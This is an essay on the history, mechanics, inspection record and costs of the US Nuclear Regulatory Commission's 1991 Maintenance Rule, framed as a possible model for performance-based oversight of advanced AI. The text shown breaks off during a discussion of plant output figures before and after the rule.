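# The NRC Maintenance Rule as a Model of Performance-Based Regulation for AI

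## Why the NRC wrote a rule about results

The Maintenance Rule is a United States regulation on the upkeep of nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, published it on 10 July 1991 as section 50.65 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.65), and it took effect five years later. The rule requires each licensee, the company licensed to run a plant, to monitor whether its maintenance keeps important equipment working, but lets the licensee set the goals and decide how to do the maintenance. This arrangement is relevant to the oversight of advanced AI because an AI regulator may also have to judge whether safety work succeeds without knowing enough to specify it.

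The rule covers two groups of equipment, which NRC documents call "structures, systems and components". The first is safety-related equipment, which keeps the reactor's coolant contained, shuts the reactor down, or limits a release of radiation. The second is part of the "balance of plant", the turbines, condensers, feedwater pumps and other machinery that a coal-fired station would also have. Failures in this second group can start an accident or make one worse. *Maintaining the Atom* (Miller, 2019), a history of the rule, traces the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to maintenance on a condensate polisher, a water purifier on the steam side of the plant. Workers had also left valves on the backup feedwater line closed after a test. Yet most balance-of-plant equipment lay outside the NRC's regulations through the 1980s, as the agency's senior staff official, Callan (1997), recalled in *Maintenance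 Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned*.

### Three kinds of regulation

Prescriptive regulation specifies the actions a firm must take or the designs it must use. Performance-based regulation specifies a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The NRC's *Performance-based regulation* also defines the term by measurable outcomes. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan, monitor and correct how it handles a risk.

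Take the emergency diesel generator, which powers a plant's safety equipment when the outside grid fails. With invented numbers, the three versions of a maintenance requirement might run as follows:

- **Prescriptive:** change the generator's oil every six months and its fuel filters every year.
- **Performance-based:** the generator must start on at least 98 of every 100 attempts.
- **Management-based:** write a maintenance plan for the generator, record each failure, find the cause and revise the plan.

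An inspector would check the oil-change log in one case, the record of starts in another, and the plan and its revisions in the last. Petrone, Correia and Black (1995), in *Lessons Learned from Early Implementation of the Maintenance Rule*, describe the trade-off as NRC staff saw it. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, because licensee and inspector both know what counts as compliance, but they can stop a plant from using the most effective method. Rules about results let the plant find that method but leave more room to argue over whether it has complied.

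The Maintenance Rule combines performance-based and management-based regulation. Inspectors look at how equipment performs, but the NRC did not write a figure like "98 of every 100" into the rule. Each licensee chooses its own figure and must act when the equipment misses it. The rule also has prescriptive parts, among which Callan listed the criteria for which equipment the rule covers and the duty to evaluate maintenance periodically.

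### Maintenance in the 1980s

The NRC began work on a maintenance programme plan in 1984. Its staff had found that existing rules gave "no clear programmatic treatment of preventive maintenance", meaning work done before something breaks. The staff also lacked a good measure of whether maintenance was succeeding. At a meeting that May, which Miller reproduces, a staff member named Booher called the rate of scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) the "ultimate indicator". Another participant, Ebersole, objected that a scram is the end of a chain of events that someone should have stopped earlier, which implies that a useful measure would have to detect trouble sooner.

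The staff then studied plant records from 1980 to 1985. Component failures accounted for 64 per cent of forced-outage time. Maintenance-related events made up 39 per cent of licensees' incident reports in 1984 and 48 per cent in 1985. About three quarters of the automatic activations of engineered safety features in those two years came from maintenance, testing or component failure. Communication was also poor. In 35 incidents, people worked on the wrong reactor unit or the wrong one of several duplicate systems. Operations staff were frequently at fault in these incidents, often while preparing equipment for maintenance.

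Some of these numbers are weaker evidence about maintenance than they appear. When the staff presented them to the five commissioners in January 1988, Commissioner Bernthal asked which hardware failures could not be blamed on maintenance (transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Status of Maintenance Program and Policy Statement*, 1988). Victor Stello, then the NRC's senior staff official, named cracked pump shafts and cracked reactor pipes, which came from design and could not have been prevented by maintenance. The 64 per cent figure includes failures of that sort.

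The evidence that things were getting worse was mixed. *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* (Lochbaum 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a rising number of safety problems from inadequate maintenance, and the incident reports support this. But the staff had only two years of data on safety systems, and the overall reliability of plant equipment had improved over the full six years. There was stronger evidence that the quality of maintenance varied widely from plant to plant and that bad maintenance was setting off safety systems.

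### The 1988 proposal and its critics

Stello told the commissioners at the same briefing that he did not yet know how to write a maintenance rule. It could list the elements of a maintenance programme in detail, or just require each plant to write a plan and send it to the NRC for approval. He was wary of the detailed version because prescriptive rules "very often are a problem". His colleague Jack Roe said the existing requirements were fragmented across plants' technical specifications, quality-assurance rules and inspection programmes.

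On 23 March 1988 the Commission issued a policy statement that told licensees what it expected of their maintenance and announced that a rule would follow. In July the staff met about 300 industry participants in Washington. Stello opened by telling them that the decision to have a rule was already made. The staff presented five options, ranging from performance-based to prescriptive, and argued for the performance-based end. They concluded afterwards that a prescriptive rule might impede the improvements that plants had begun on their own and weaken the industry's responsibility for finding and fixing its problems. Miller reports that the staff also conceded they were not ready to recommend a uniform set of maintenance indicators.

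The NRC's proposal of November 1988 was mainly management-based. It required each licensee to have a maintenance programme, assess it regularly and improve it. The NRC may have chosen this form because a performance-based rule is hard to write without an agreed measure of performance. The draft guide it published in August 1989 gave much more detail on what a good programme should contain, from analysing the causes of failures to testing equipment after repair.

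Three commissioners voted for the proposal, Thomas Roberts voted against it, and a fifth commissioner did not take part. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1988), the memo recording the vote, includes Roberts's dissent in full. Roberts believed that good maintenance was necessary for safety but that this rule was not. The staff's data showed maintenance improving, and the NRC had already penalised licensees for poor maintenance under its existing powers. His sharpest criticism was that the text gave no basis for deciding when a programme was effective, and he called it "a rule of form but no substance". He also quoted the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of technical advisers, which expected a rule to push plants towards uniformity and so make some of the better programmes worse.

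The cost analysis attached to the memo rested on little knowledge of what the proposal would require. Its central case assumed that a quarter of 110 plants would need to upgrade their preventive maintenance, at an average of $56 million each. The total would be around $300 million if only 5 per cent of plants needed the work, and about $4.6 billion under the most demanding assumptions. The analysts explained that nobody had good current figures on how many plants had weak maintenance, and that the standard plants would have to meet did not yet exist.

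In June 1989 the Commission put the rule on hold for 18 months, counted from the revised policy statement it issued that December. Under the terms recorded by Chilk (1989) in *Amendment to 10 CFR 50 Related to Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plants*, the staff would watch whether the industry kept improving and would work with volunteer utilities to find quantitative indicators of maintenance performance, which had been missing in 1988. Roberts and fellow commissioner James Curtiss asked the staff to identify the utilities that needed to improve and to state the improvements as "end results, not the process".

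By spring 1991 the case for any rule looked weaker. NRC inspection teams had been visiting every site since July 1988 and had found that maintenance programmes were adequate and improving. The staff recommended that the Commission drop the rule and issue another policy statement. The advisory committee agreed in its letter *Staff Evaluation and Recommendations on Maintenance Rulemaking* (1991), adding that the NRC could deal with the few poor performers by enforcing its existing regulations.

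However, in *Nuclear Regulation* (1990), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had advised the NRC to base its decision largely on whether it could enforce corrective action in all areas of a plant, including the balance of plant. Better average performance did not settle that question, because a plant could still get worse in an area where the NRC had little power to act.

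### The final rule

The Commission overrode its staff and adopted a rule that differed from the 1988 proposal. The new rule required licensees to monitor the *effectiveness* of maintenance and did not spell out what a programme should contain. In the press release announcing the rule, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Requires Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plant Maintenance Programs* (1991), the Commission accepted that programmes were adequate and improving. But inspection teams had kept finding the same weaknesses. Licensees did not investigate the causes of failures thoroughly enough, so the failures recurred, and they did not track how equipment performed over time or weigh risk when they scheduled work. The industry had offered a one-time assessment of every plant's programme, spread over four years. The Commission replied that these assessments "will not alone suffice", because someone had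 to keep checking that the equipment could do its job. It also noted that no individual licensee had made a written commitment.

On this diagnosis, a programme requirement would have addressed the wrong problem. A plant could have a complete programme on paper and still repair the same pump three times for the same fault. It could also do too much maintenance. Petrone and colleagues report that the Commission was concerned about events that began or grew worse because equipment was out of service for maintenance, while most existing requirements did not make licensees routinely assess how often important equipment was available. Before 1991, many of the requirements for plants were technical specifications, which dictated what equipment must be in service, how long it could be out and how to test it. Kadambi, Wallace and colleagues observe in *Risk-informed, performance-based safety* that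 these requirements were meant to produce good performance, but that the performance itself was "neither explicitly required nor explicitly confirmed".

The Commission's published reasons mostly explain why plants needed continuous monitoring. The argument against prescribing the maintenance itself, which comes from the 1988 debate, was that a detailed programme rule would discourage plants from improving on their own and pull the best of them towards the average. Roberts and the advisory committee had cited the risk of uniformity in opposing any rule at all. A rule about results met part of that objection because a plant could keep an unusual programme that worked. It also partly answered Roberts's complaint that nobody could tell when a programme was good enough, although the answer now depended on goals that the licensee would set.

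The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), had reservations at first. In August 1991 it wrote to the NRC's chairman that the decision had surprised it and that nobody outside the agency had had a chance to comment on "a completely new concept of performance-based regulation" (NUMARC, 1991). NUMARC liked the concept and had been urging the NRC to try it, but it objected to starting with something as broad as maintenance. It argued that a pilot on the reliability of emergency diesel generators would have exposed the problems on a smaller scale. It also worried about how inspectors would enforce such a general rule.

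These were fair criticisms, and the long lead time partly answered them. The 1988 proposal had allowed two years before compliance. The final rule allowed five, two for writing guidance and three for plants to put it into practice. NUMARC published an industry guideline in May 1993, and the NRC endorsed it the next month. From September 1994 to March 1995, NRC teams tested a draft inspection procedure at nine volunteer plants, which gave the industry a trial, but only after the rule was law. Petrone and colleagues note that NUMARC had also asked to see the inspection procedure early, while drafting its guideline, because it wanted the details that the rule left out.

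### Was it the first?

*Implementation of the final maintenance rule*, in the American Nuclear Society (ANS) magazine *Nuclear News*, described the rule as the first performance-based regulation the NRC had issued. The NRC's *Reports and guidance documents; availability, etc*, a notice about lessons from inspections, called it the first "risk-informed performance-based regulation". Neither statement comes with a comparison to earlier rules.

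The "risk-informed" half of the rule's description was applied in hindsight. Callan wrote in 1997 that the term was not in general use when the Commission issued the rule, and that risk analysis came in largely through the way the industry implemented the rule.

The other half depends on what counts as performance-based. Nuclear regulators had set limits on results long before 1991. 10 CFR Part 20 caps the radiation dose a worker may receive, and 10 CFR 50.46, which dates from 1974, caps the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel in a loss-of-coolant accident at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Both began under the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, so they do not strictly contradict *Nuclear News*, but they show that regulators were already setting limits and leaving much of the method to the licensee. The cladding limit, however, applies to a calculation about a hypothetical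 accident, while the Maintenance Rule deals with the record of equipment in daily use and changes a licensee's obligations with that record. The claim to be first is more plausible if "performance-based" means only rules of this second kind.

The Maintenance Rule can safely be called an early results-oriented rule at the NRC. In 1992, NRC staff were still working to make three other regulations less prescriptive, and in 1995 Petrone and colleagues could find no formal definition of a results-oriented rule. The agency settled its definitions in a 1998 white paper.

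N. Prasad Kadambi, who worked at the NRC for 25 years and reviewed reports on maintenance-related events, makes a more modest claim. In ANS's *RIPB regulations* (2024), he says he "feels" that the Maintenance Rule was the first time the NRC confronted the difficulty of avoiding prescription, and that the staff's first response to anything was quite often to prescribe. His recollection, decades later, cannot establish that no earlier rule raised the same difficulty, but the 1988 record fits the difficulty he describes. Stello was openly unsure how detailed the rule should be, and within months of arguing for a performance-based option, the staff produced a requirement for programmes.

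## How the rule works, from goals to corrective action

The regulation is only a few hundred words long. Paragraph (a)(1) requires a licensee to monitor equipment against goals that the licensee sets, and to take "appropriate corrective action" when the equipment misses them. Paragraph (a)(2) lifts that duty where the licensee has shown that preventive maintenance keeps the equipment working. Paragraph (a)(3) requires the licensee to periodically evaluate its goals, monitoring, and preventive maintenance, (a)(4) requires it to assess risk before maintenance, and (b) defines which equipment the rule covers. The text does not specify how reliable a pump must be, which failures count, or how long a licensee must monitor equipment after repairing it.

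Most of that detail comes from the industry's 1993 guideline, NUMARC 93-01. NUMARC's successor, the Nuclear Energy Institute, has revised it several times. The 2015 version, *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants*, has 70 pages of main text. The NRC endorses the guideline, with some exceptions, in its Regulatory Guide 1.160. Neither document is binding. An early edition of the regulatory guide, *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1995), allows licensees to use other methods, but the NRC judges those case by case, so following the guideline is the safer choice.

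Changes to these documents can change what a licensee must do in practice while the regulation stays the same. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, US plants adopted extra emergency strategies known as FLEX. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) recounts that industry representatives and NRC staff then met several times to discuss how FLEX affected the rule's scope, and that the industry revised the guideline. The regulation may change too. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal to rewrite core parts of the NRC's reactor regulations, including Part 50, which contains the Maintenance Rule.

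### Which equipment is in scope

Paragraph (b) covers safety-related equipment, such as the emergency diesel generator, that must keep working during a design-basis event, an accident that the plant's design must withstand. It also covers other equipment if operators rely on it to mitigate an accident or use it in emergency procedures, or if its failure could stop safety-related equipment from working, cause a scram, or set off a safety system.

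With enough speculation, those last criteria could cover almost anything in a plant. The guideline therefore tells licensees to consider failures that have already happened, at their own plant or a similar one, and failures that existing safety analyses have identified. They do not have to search for hypothetical interactions between systems. This keeps the list manageable, but a new kind of failure may fall outside the rule until it has happened once.

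The rule also covers an item only for the function that brought it into scope. The Nuclear Energy Institute compares two plants where each circulating water pump can supply half the cooling the condenser needs. The plant with two pumps scrams (shuts down its reactor rapidly) when one fails, so the licensee must investigate. The plant with three pumps keeps running, so the same failure does not count, even if it happens again a few weeks later.

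### Ranking the generator by risk

The licensee next decides how closely to watch the generator. Equipment that contributes significantly to risk gets its own performance criteria. So does standby equipment, because a fault in an idle machine can go unnoticed until a test or an emergency. Most other equipment shares plant-wide criteria, such as the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation.

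A common tool for the ranking is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment failure rates and accident sequences to estimate how likely an accident is. One of its outputs is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. The guideline has three tests for whether an item is probably risk-significant:

- **Risk achievement worth:** the core damage frequency at least doubles if the item always fails.
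- **Risk reduction worth:** the core damage frequency falls by more than about 0.5 per cent if the item never fails.
- **Core damage contribution:** the item appears in the combinations of failures that together account for about 90 per cent of the core damage frequency.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's core damage frequency is 4 in 100,000 per year. It triples to 12 in 100,000 if the generator always fails and falls by 10 per cent, to 3.6 in 100,000, if the generator never fails, so the generator passes both tests. The tests can also give different results. A valve that almost never fails, but whose failure would be disastrous, has a high risk achievement worth and a low risk reduction worth, because making it perfect would barely lower the core damage frequency.

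A licensee that uses PRA for the ranking should assemble a panel of people who know the plant's risk model, operations and maintenance to draw up the final list. The panel compensates for the model's limits, which include its assumptions and the minor accident sequences it leaves out. Generators are one of the easier cases because, as the NRC noted in 1995, both industry and NRC studies had shown emergency power sources to be significant to risk.

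### Setting the criteria

The regulation uses only the word "goal", but the guideline distinguishes a goal from a performance criterion. A performance criterion is the ordinary limit for an item, and a goal is what the licensee sets after the item has missed its criterion. A generator that performs acceptably has (a)(2) status, and the licensee tracks it against the criterion. If its performance becomes unacceptable, it can move to (a)(1) status, where the licensee tracks its recovery against a goal.

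Under the regulation, monitoring against goals is the general duty, and (a)(2) is an exemption the licensee must earn. The guideline reverses this order. Equipment started in (a)(2) when the rule took effect in July 1996 unless its recent record was unacceptable, so licensees could concentrate on the equipment that was performing poorly.

The generator needs one criterion for reliability, meaning how often it works when called on, and another for time out of service. Many licensees had already committed to keep generator reliability at 0.95 or 0.975, which allows 5 or 2.5 failures per 100 demands, under a separate regulation on station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant). The NRC accepts those figures as criteria under the Maintenance Rule. The limit on time out of service can come from the plant's PRA. If the PRA is based on the generator being available 95 per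 cent of the time and the true figure is 90 per cent, the plant is riskier than the PRA indicates.

Tying the criteria to the PRA makes it harder for a licensee to choose an easy target, but the licensee can still do so. It may adjust the PRA's assumptions when it judges this necessary, and an investigation into a missed criterion can end with a change to the criterion. The regulation adds only that goals must be "commensurate with safety" and, where practical, take account of industry-wide experience.

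### Counting failures and hours

Some breakdowns have nothing to do with maintenance, as Stello conceded to the commissioners in 1988. The guideline therefore defines a maintenance-preventable functional failure as the loss of an item's required function that proper maintenance should have prevented. If the generator fails to start because a mechanic followed an incorrect procedure or nobody lubricated it, the failure counts. An initial failure from a manufacturing defect does not count, and neither does a failure caused by an operator's error unrelated to maintenance. Later failures from the same defect may not count either if the licensee weighs their consequences and decides that a redesign is not worth the cost. The licensee decides which failures count, so it has some influence over its own measured performance.

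A preventable failure is "repetitive" if the same item fails again from the same maintenance-related cause. In the guideline's example, a motor-operated valve fails to close because someone installed its spring pack incorrectly. A second failure from that cause is repetitive and means the earlier correction did not work, but a later failure from a badly installed set screw is not repetitive.

The measure of time out of service is simpler:

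unavailability = (planned + unplanned hours out of service) ÷ hours for which the plant needs the equipment

If a plant needs the generator all year (8,760 hours) and the generator is out for 60 hours of planned maintenance and 20 hours of repairs, its unavailability is 80 ÷ 8,760, or 0.9 per cent. Testing time also counts as unavailability unless a real emergency signal would override the test or an operator could restore the generator promptly in a few simple steps. Licensees can ignore tests that make the generator unavailable for less than 15 minutes.

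### Into (a)(1) and back

When the generator misses a criterion, the licensee must find out why. Because the generator is risk-significant, the licensee should also investigate a preventable failure even if the generator still meets its criteria. The investigation can range from noting an obvious cause to performing a formal root-cause analysis.

The generator moves to (a)(1) if a preventable failure makes it miss a criterion or recurs from the same cause after a repair. It can stay in (a)(2) if maintenance was not at fault, or after a single preventable failure that the licensee has investigated and corrected, provided the generator is still within its limits. In (a)(1), the goal is usually the same figure as the criterion it missed. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns against judging a maintenance programme by the number of items in (a)(1), because the number can vary for reasons unrelated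 to quality. Penalising a high number would also tempt licensees to leave failing equipment in (a)(2).

The generator can return to (a)(2) after acceptable performance over three test periods if tests are no more than six months apart, or after two successive good tests if they are further apart. The licensee can also return it after an approved technical assessment that the cause is known and corrected. Three good tests are weak evidence by themselves, because a generator that fails 5 times in 100 would pass three single-start tests in a row about 86 per cent of the time. The case for returning it depends mainly on whether the licensee found the right cause.

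### What a failure count can detect

Safety equipment fails rarely, so licensees have to judge it from small samples. The following example is illustrative. A generator has a target of 1 failure per 100 demands. The licensee starts it 50 times in two years, and two failures trigger a review. If every start has the same chance of failure, *p*, and the starts are independent, the chance of at least two failures is:

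1 − (1 − *p*)^50 − 50*p*(1 − *p*)^49

For a generator exactly on target, *p* is 0.01 and the chance of a review is about 9 per cent. For a generator five times worse, *p* is 0.05 and the chance is about 72 per cent, so the bad generator escapes review about 28 per cent of the time. A different trigger reduces one kind of error and increases the other:

| Failures needed to trigger review | Chance of review, generator on target | Chance of review, generator five times worse |
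|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% |
| 3 | 1% | 46% |

More data reduces both errors. With 100 starts over four years and a trigger of three failures, the licensee would review the bad generator 88 per cent of the time and the good one 8 per cent of the time. But the plant might then depend on a bad generator for up to four years before the licensee noticed.

Investigating individual failures partly makes up for this weakness. The 28 per cent consists of a 20 per cent chance that the bad generator fails exactly once and an 8 per cent chance that it does not fail at all. If it fails once and the failure was preventable, the licensee should still look for the cause. The example's target is also stricter than the real commitments. At a plant committed to a reliability of 0.95, the generator that is "five times worse" would be exactly on target.

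### Balancing reliability against time out of service

Maintenance prevents failures, but it often takes equipment out of service. Paragraph (a)(3) requires the licensee to evaluate its monitoring, goals and preventive maintenance at least once per refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between evaluations. The licensee must adjust them where necessary to balance preventing failures against keeping equipment available.

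If *u* is the generator's unavailability and *p* its chance of failing on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed is roughly *u* + (1 − *u*)*p*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the generator is out of service for 80 hours a year and fails on 2 per cent of demands, which gives a combined figure of 2.9 per cent. If more frequent overhauls halve the failure rate to 1 per cent but raise the time out of service to 240 hours, the combined figure rises to 3.7 per cent. The generator is now less likely to work in an emergency, even though it fails on fewer demands. The licensee might do better to replace some overhauls with checks that leave the generator in service, such as vibration analysis.

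The 1991 text required this evaluation every year. NUMARC argued that a year gave too little data, and that some tests were possible only during refuelling. The NRC agreed and changed the interval before the rule took effect, in an amendment published as *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1993). One commenter objected that a longer interval might help hide improperly delayed maintenance. The NRC answered that a longer record would make trends easier to recognise, and told another critic that licensees would still have to monitor equipment against goals. The example supports the NRC's position, because with only one year's 25 starts, a two-failure trigger would catch the bad generator about 36 per cent of the time.

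### Assessing risk before maintenance

Equipment can have a good two-year average and still leave a plant at risk on a particular day. If a plant takes two generators out of service at once, it has little protection against a grid failure, even if each generator has an excellent record. The 1991 rule addressed this in one sentence of (a)(3), under which licensees "should" take account of all the equipment that was out of service.

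Callan (1998) explained to the commissioners that "should" did not create an obligation. The problem had become more urgent because plants were doing more maintenance with the reactor running, partly to shorten refuelling shutdowns as electricity markets deregulated. The time limits in technical specifications did not solve it because they were based on a single random failure, not the deliberate removal of several items. Inspectors had also found sites that skipped assessments. The Nuclear Energy Institute itself recommended changing "should" to "shall".

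The NRC added paragraph (a)(4) in July 1999. Before doing maintenance, a licensee "shall assess and manage the increase in risk that may result", whether the reactor is running or shut down. The licensee can do this qualitatively, by checking which safety functions the work affects and what backups remain. It can also use the PRA to calculate the added probability of core damage:

added probability = (core damage frequency during the work − baseline frequency) × duration

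The guideline offers these thresholds as one acceptable approach:

| Added probability of core damage | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Normal work controls |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Consider factors outside the model and take steps to manage the risk |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Do not normally enter this condition voluntarily |

In the earlier invented example, removing the generator raises the core damage frequency from 4 to 12 in 100,000 per year. Three days of work adds about 0.7 in a million to the probability of core damage, which calls only for normal controls. Two weeks adds about 3 in a million. The licensee might then brief the crew on the risk, work around the clock, and keep other work away from the switchyard, where a mistake could cut off power from the grid. If a second generator were also out and the frequency rose to 150 in 100,000 per year, three days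 would add about 12 in a million, and the licensee should normally avoid that combination.

When only one item is out of service for its planned time, the guideline lets the licensee limit the assessment to unusual outside conditions, such as severe weather or an unstable grid. The licensee does not have to document the basis for each assessment as long as it follows its established process.

### A hybrid of two kinds of regulation

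The guideline describes the rule as performance-based, but the description fits some paragraphs better than others:

| Paragraph | What the licensee must do | Kind of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Set goals, monitor equipment against them and correct poor performance | Management-based, with a performance trigger |
| (a)(2) | Show that preventive maintenance works, in exchange for relief from (a)(1) | Mainly performance-based |
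| (a)(3) | Evaluate the programme periodically and balance reliability against time out of service | Management-based, with a prescribed interval |
| (a)(4) | Assess and manage risk before maintenance | Management-based |
| (b) | Apply the rule to a defined set of equipment | Prescriptive |

A licensee breaches the rule if it does not respond adequately to a missed goal. Missing the goal is not in itself a breach, as exceeding an NRC limit would be, because the licensee sets its own goals. An inspector therefore cannot determine compliance from the generator's record of starts alone, and must also judge whether the goal was reasonable and whether the licensee found and fixed the cause of the failures.

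## What inspections found and whether plants became safer

The NRC inspected licensees' programmes first and left inspection by results for later, because inspectors had to judge the goals as well as the results. Callan told the commissioners in 1997 that the staff could not rely on results alone until they were confident that each programme would detect poor maintenance and lead the licensee to correct it.

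### How inspectors judged a licensee's goals

The NRC planned a "baseline" inspection of every licensee's programme. Each took three weeks, with one week to prepare, one at the plant and one to write up the findings. The smallest team had six people: a leader, four inspectors and someone from headquarters who kept judgements consistent between sites. One inspector had to be a PRA expert because every licensee inspected by early 1997 had used PRA, although the rule does not require it.

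Petrone and colleagues describe how inspectors checked scope on the pilot visits. The team read each plant's safety analysis and emergency procedures, listed the equipment it thought the rule covered, and compared that list with the licensee's. It then sampled equipment with (a)(2) status and looked for items whose record should have moved them to (a)(1).

The goals were harder to check because there was no standard answer. Two plants of similar design could have different numbers of items in scope and different performance criteria and still both comply. Inspectors therefore looked for a sound technical basis for each number, which they could compare with the reliability assumed in the plant's own PRA. The NRC held 36 training sessions for this work, and 134 of its staff took the three-day course for baseline inspectors. Callan concluded that a performance-based rule probably takes more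 of a regulator's resources than a prescriptive one.

### The nine volunteer plants

The nine plants that NRC teams visited in 1994 and 1995 had interpreted the rule quite differently, putting between 37 and 69 per cent of their systems and structures in scope. The teams thought two plants had missed nothing, six had missed one to four items, and one had missed 15.

One dispute was about a circulating water system, which cools the condenser. The licensee had left it out because it had never caused a scram, it had four separate sets of pumps and pipes, and operators would have time to react if it failed. The team rejected these arguments. The rule covers systems whose failure "could cause" a scram, so on the team's reading a licensee has to assume that the system fails, even if it never has. The licensee also called the failure hypothetical, which would have exempted the system under the industry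 guideline. The team replied that the exemption was for combinations of events that nobody had experienced or analysed, whereas a scram was the expected result of losing circulating water.

Only 29 of the 874 items were in (a)(1), with between one and six at each plant. Some licensees were reluctant to use the category because they thought it would make their maintenance look ineffective. The NRC promised not to count (a)(1) items against a plant in its performance grades, and warned that leaving an item in (a)(2) after maintenance had proved ineffective would be a violation. The licensees' reluctance does not seem to have distorted many decisions at this stage, since the teams found only one system in their samples that should have been in (a)(1) but was not.

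The teams also saw the kind of repeated failure that had led the Commission to adopt the rule. At one plant, a backup feedwater pump shut down automatically because it was running too fast, and the licensee replaced a faulty logic card. The pump failed the same way twice more three months later, and again two months after that. The licensee attributed three of the four failures to a logic card. It then began requiring its expert panel to approve every proposed correction.

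At another plant, the system for taking samples after an accident had not worked in the two most recent emergency drills. Once the licensee began to apply the rule, an engineer reviewed the system's history, and the licensee cleared blocked lines, replaced leaking valves and trained the operators. Petrone and colleagues credit the rule with drawing attention to this and other equipment that was not safety-related. This is some of the most direct evidence that the rule changed what plants did, although volunteers may have been more willing to change than other licensees.

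Monitoring of buildings and other structures was weak. Most licensees gave it low priority, and several wrongly assumed that many of their structures were "inherently reliable". Some of their criteria gave no early warning of deterioration.

### The baseline inspections

The NRC carried out 68 baseline inspections at operating plants and three at plants being decommissioned between July 1996 and July 1998. Wong, Talbot and colleagues (1999) report in *Lessons Learned From Maintenance Rule Baseline Inspections* that licensees had generally followed the industry guideline, chosen the right equipment and used their expert panels well. The early inspections found more problems with performance criteria and with how licensees assessed risk before maintenance.

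Most of the early inspections found violations, but few serious ones. By February 1997 the NRC had completed 18 inspections and settled the enforcement action for 11 of them. Of those 11, two found no violations, eight led to Severity Level IV violations, the least serious grade, and one led to a Level III violation without a fine. Some of the weakest programmes belonged to licensees that had waited until the last of the five preparatory years to start work in earnest.

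The two most common problems concerned performance criteria. Many licensees could not show that their criteria were strict enough for safety. Some set the same limit on preventable failures per refuelling cycle for every item, however often the plant used it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the limit were two failures, a pump that starts 200 times in a cycle could reach it and still be 99 per cent reliable, but a generator that starts 25 times would be only 92 per cent reliable, which may be well below the figure in the plant's PRA. Many licensees also tracked either reliability or time out of service for their most important equipment, but not both, so they could not balance the two as paragraph (a)(3) requires.

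Other problems came from how licensees counted failures and scrams. Some were reluctant to classify failures as maintenance-preventable, even though such a failure is not itself a violation, and the NRC cited some of them for inadequate monitoring as a result. Some counted only automatic scrams, so they left out cases where an operator shut the reactor down by hand just before the automatic system would have done so. In its revised guide of February 1997, the NRC told licensees to count all unplanned scrams.

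The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that the NRC was citing licensees for inadequate reliability criteria based on a new staff position, and asked the agency to wait for more guidance. The NRC replied that the position was not new and the existing guidance was adequate. The regulation did already require goals to be commensurate with safety. But the NRC cited numerous licensees over their use of failure counts before it clarified, in the revised guide, how they could use them. Some licensees therefore learned what the rule required by being cited for violating it. The industry also complained that the inspections examined programmes when the rule was supposed to be about performance. The NRC agreed that they did, and said the focus on programmes was temporary.

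### Making risk assessments compulsory

The inspections had their clearest effect on the rule's text. In early 1997 the staff had seen only isolated cases of poor risk assessment before maintenance and did not think the rule needed changing. By April 1998 they had reports from 50 inspections. *Proposed Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3)* (Callan, 1998) summarised the results. All 50 licensees had a programme for assessing risk before maintenance, but five had failed to carry out assessments their own programmes required, and another 19 had weaknesses. Some of the plants that skipped an assessment appeared to have been at substantially greater risk than their operators realised.

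*Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65* (Travers, 1999) explained that once the 1999 amendment made the assessments compulsory, the severity of a violation would depend on how risky the unassessed combination of equipment was.

The Commission approved the amendment by four votes to one. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), Commissioner Diaz argued that the case for it had weakened because the staff now reported no significant problems with licensees' assessments. He also objected that the text had changed substantially since the public commented on it. The original proposal required licensees to do an assessment and use its results, while the final version required them to "assess and manage" the risk and let them limit which equipment they assessed. His objection to the late changes has some force. On the need for the amendment, however, the staff had already pointed out that licensees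 could drop a voluntary assessment whenever they liked.

### What the rule costs

In 2003 the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Requirement for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance* estimated that the rule took an average of 3,597 hours of work a year at each operating plant. At $156 an hour, this came to about $561,000. The estimate depends on the quality of a plant's existing maintenance:

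| Work, in hours per year | Satisfactory or good plant (89 plants) | Marginally satisfactory plant (15 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording performance against goals and analysing failures | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Documenting preventive maintenance | 695 | 1,400 |
| Periodic assessments | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Total | 3,495 | 4,200 |

The industry total, including 20 plants that had permanently shut down, was 375,815 hours and about $58.6 million a year. The NRC also expected to spend 510 hours a year inspecting and evaluating maintenance at each operating site, and to recover the cost through fees. It did not count these hours as a new burden because it had inspected maintenance before the rule existed.

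These figures are rough estimates based on the NRC's assumptions about staffing, such as two-thirds of one person's time for the periodic assessments. They cover collecting and analyzing information, but not any extra repairs, spare parts or lost output that followed from what licensees learned. The rule's full cost could therefore be higher, or lower if better monitoring prevented expensive shutdowns.

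### The plant record before and after

US nuclear plants performed much better after the rule than before it, but the timing does not clearly show that the rule was the cause. According to the US Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 66 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Output had already reached 77 per cent by 1995, the year before the rule took effect. It fell to 71 per cent in 1997, when several plants were shut for long periods, and then rose quickly.

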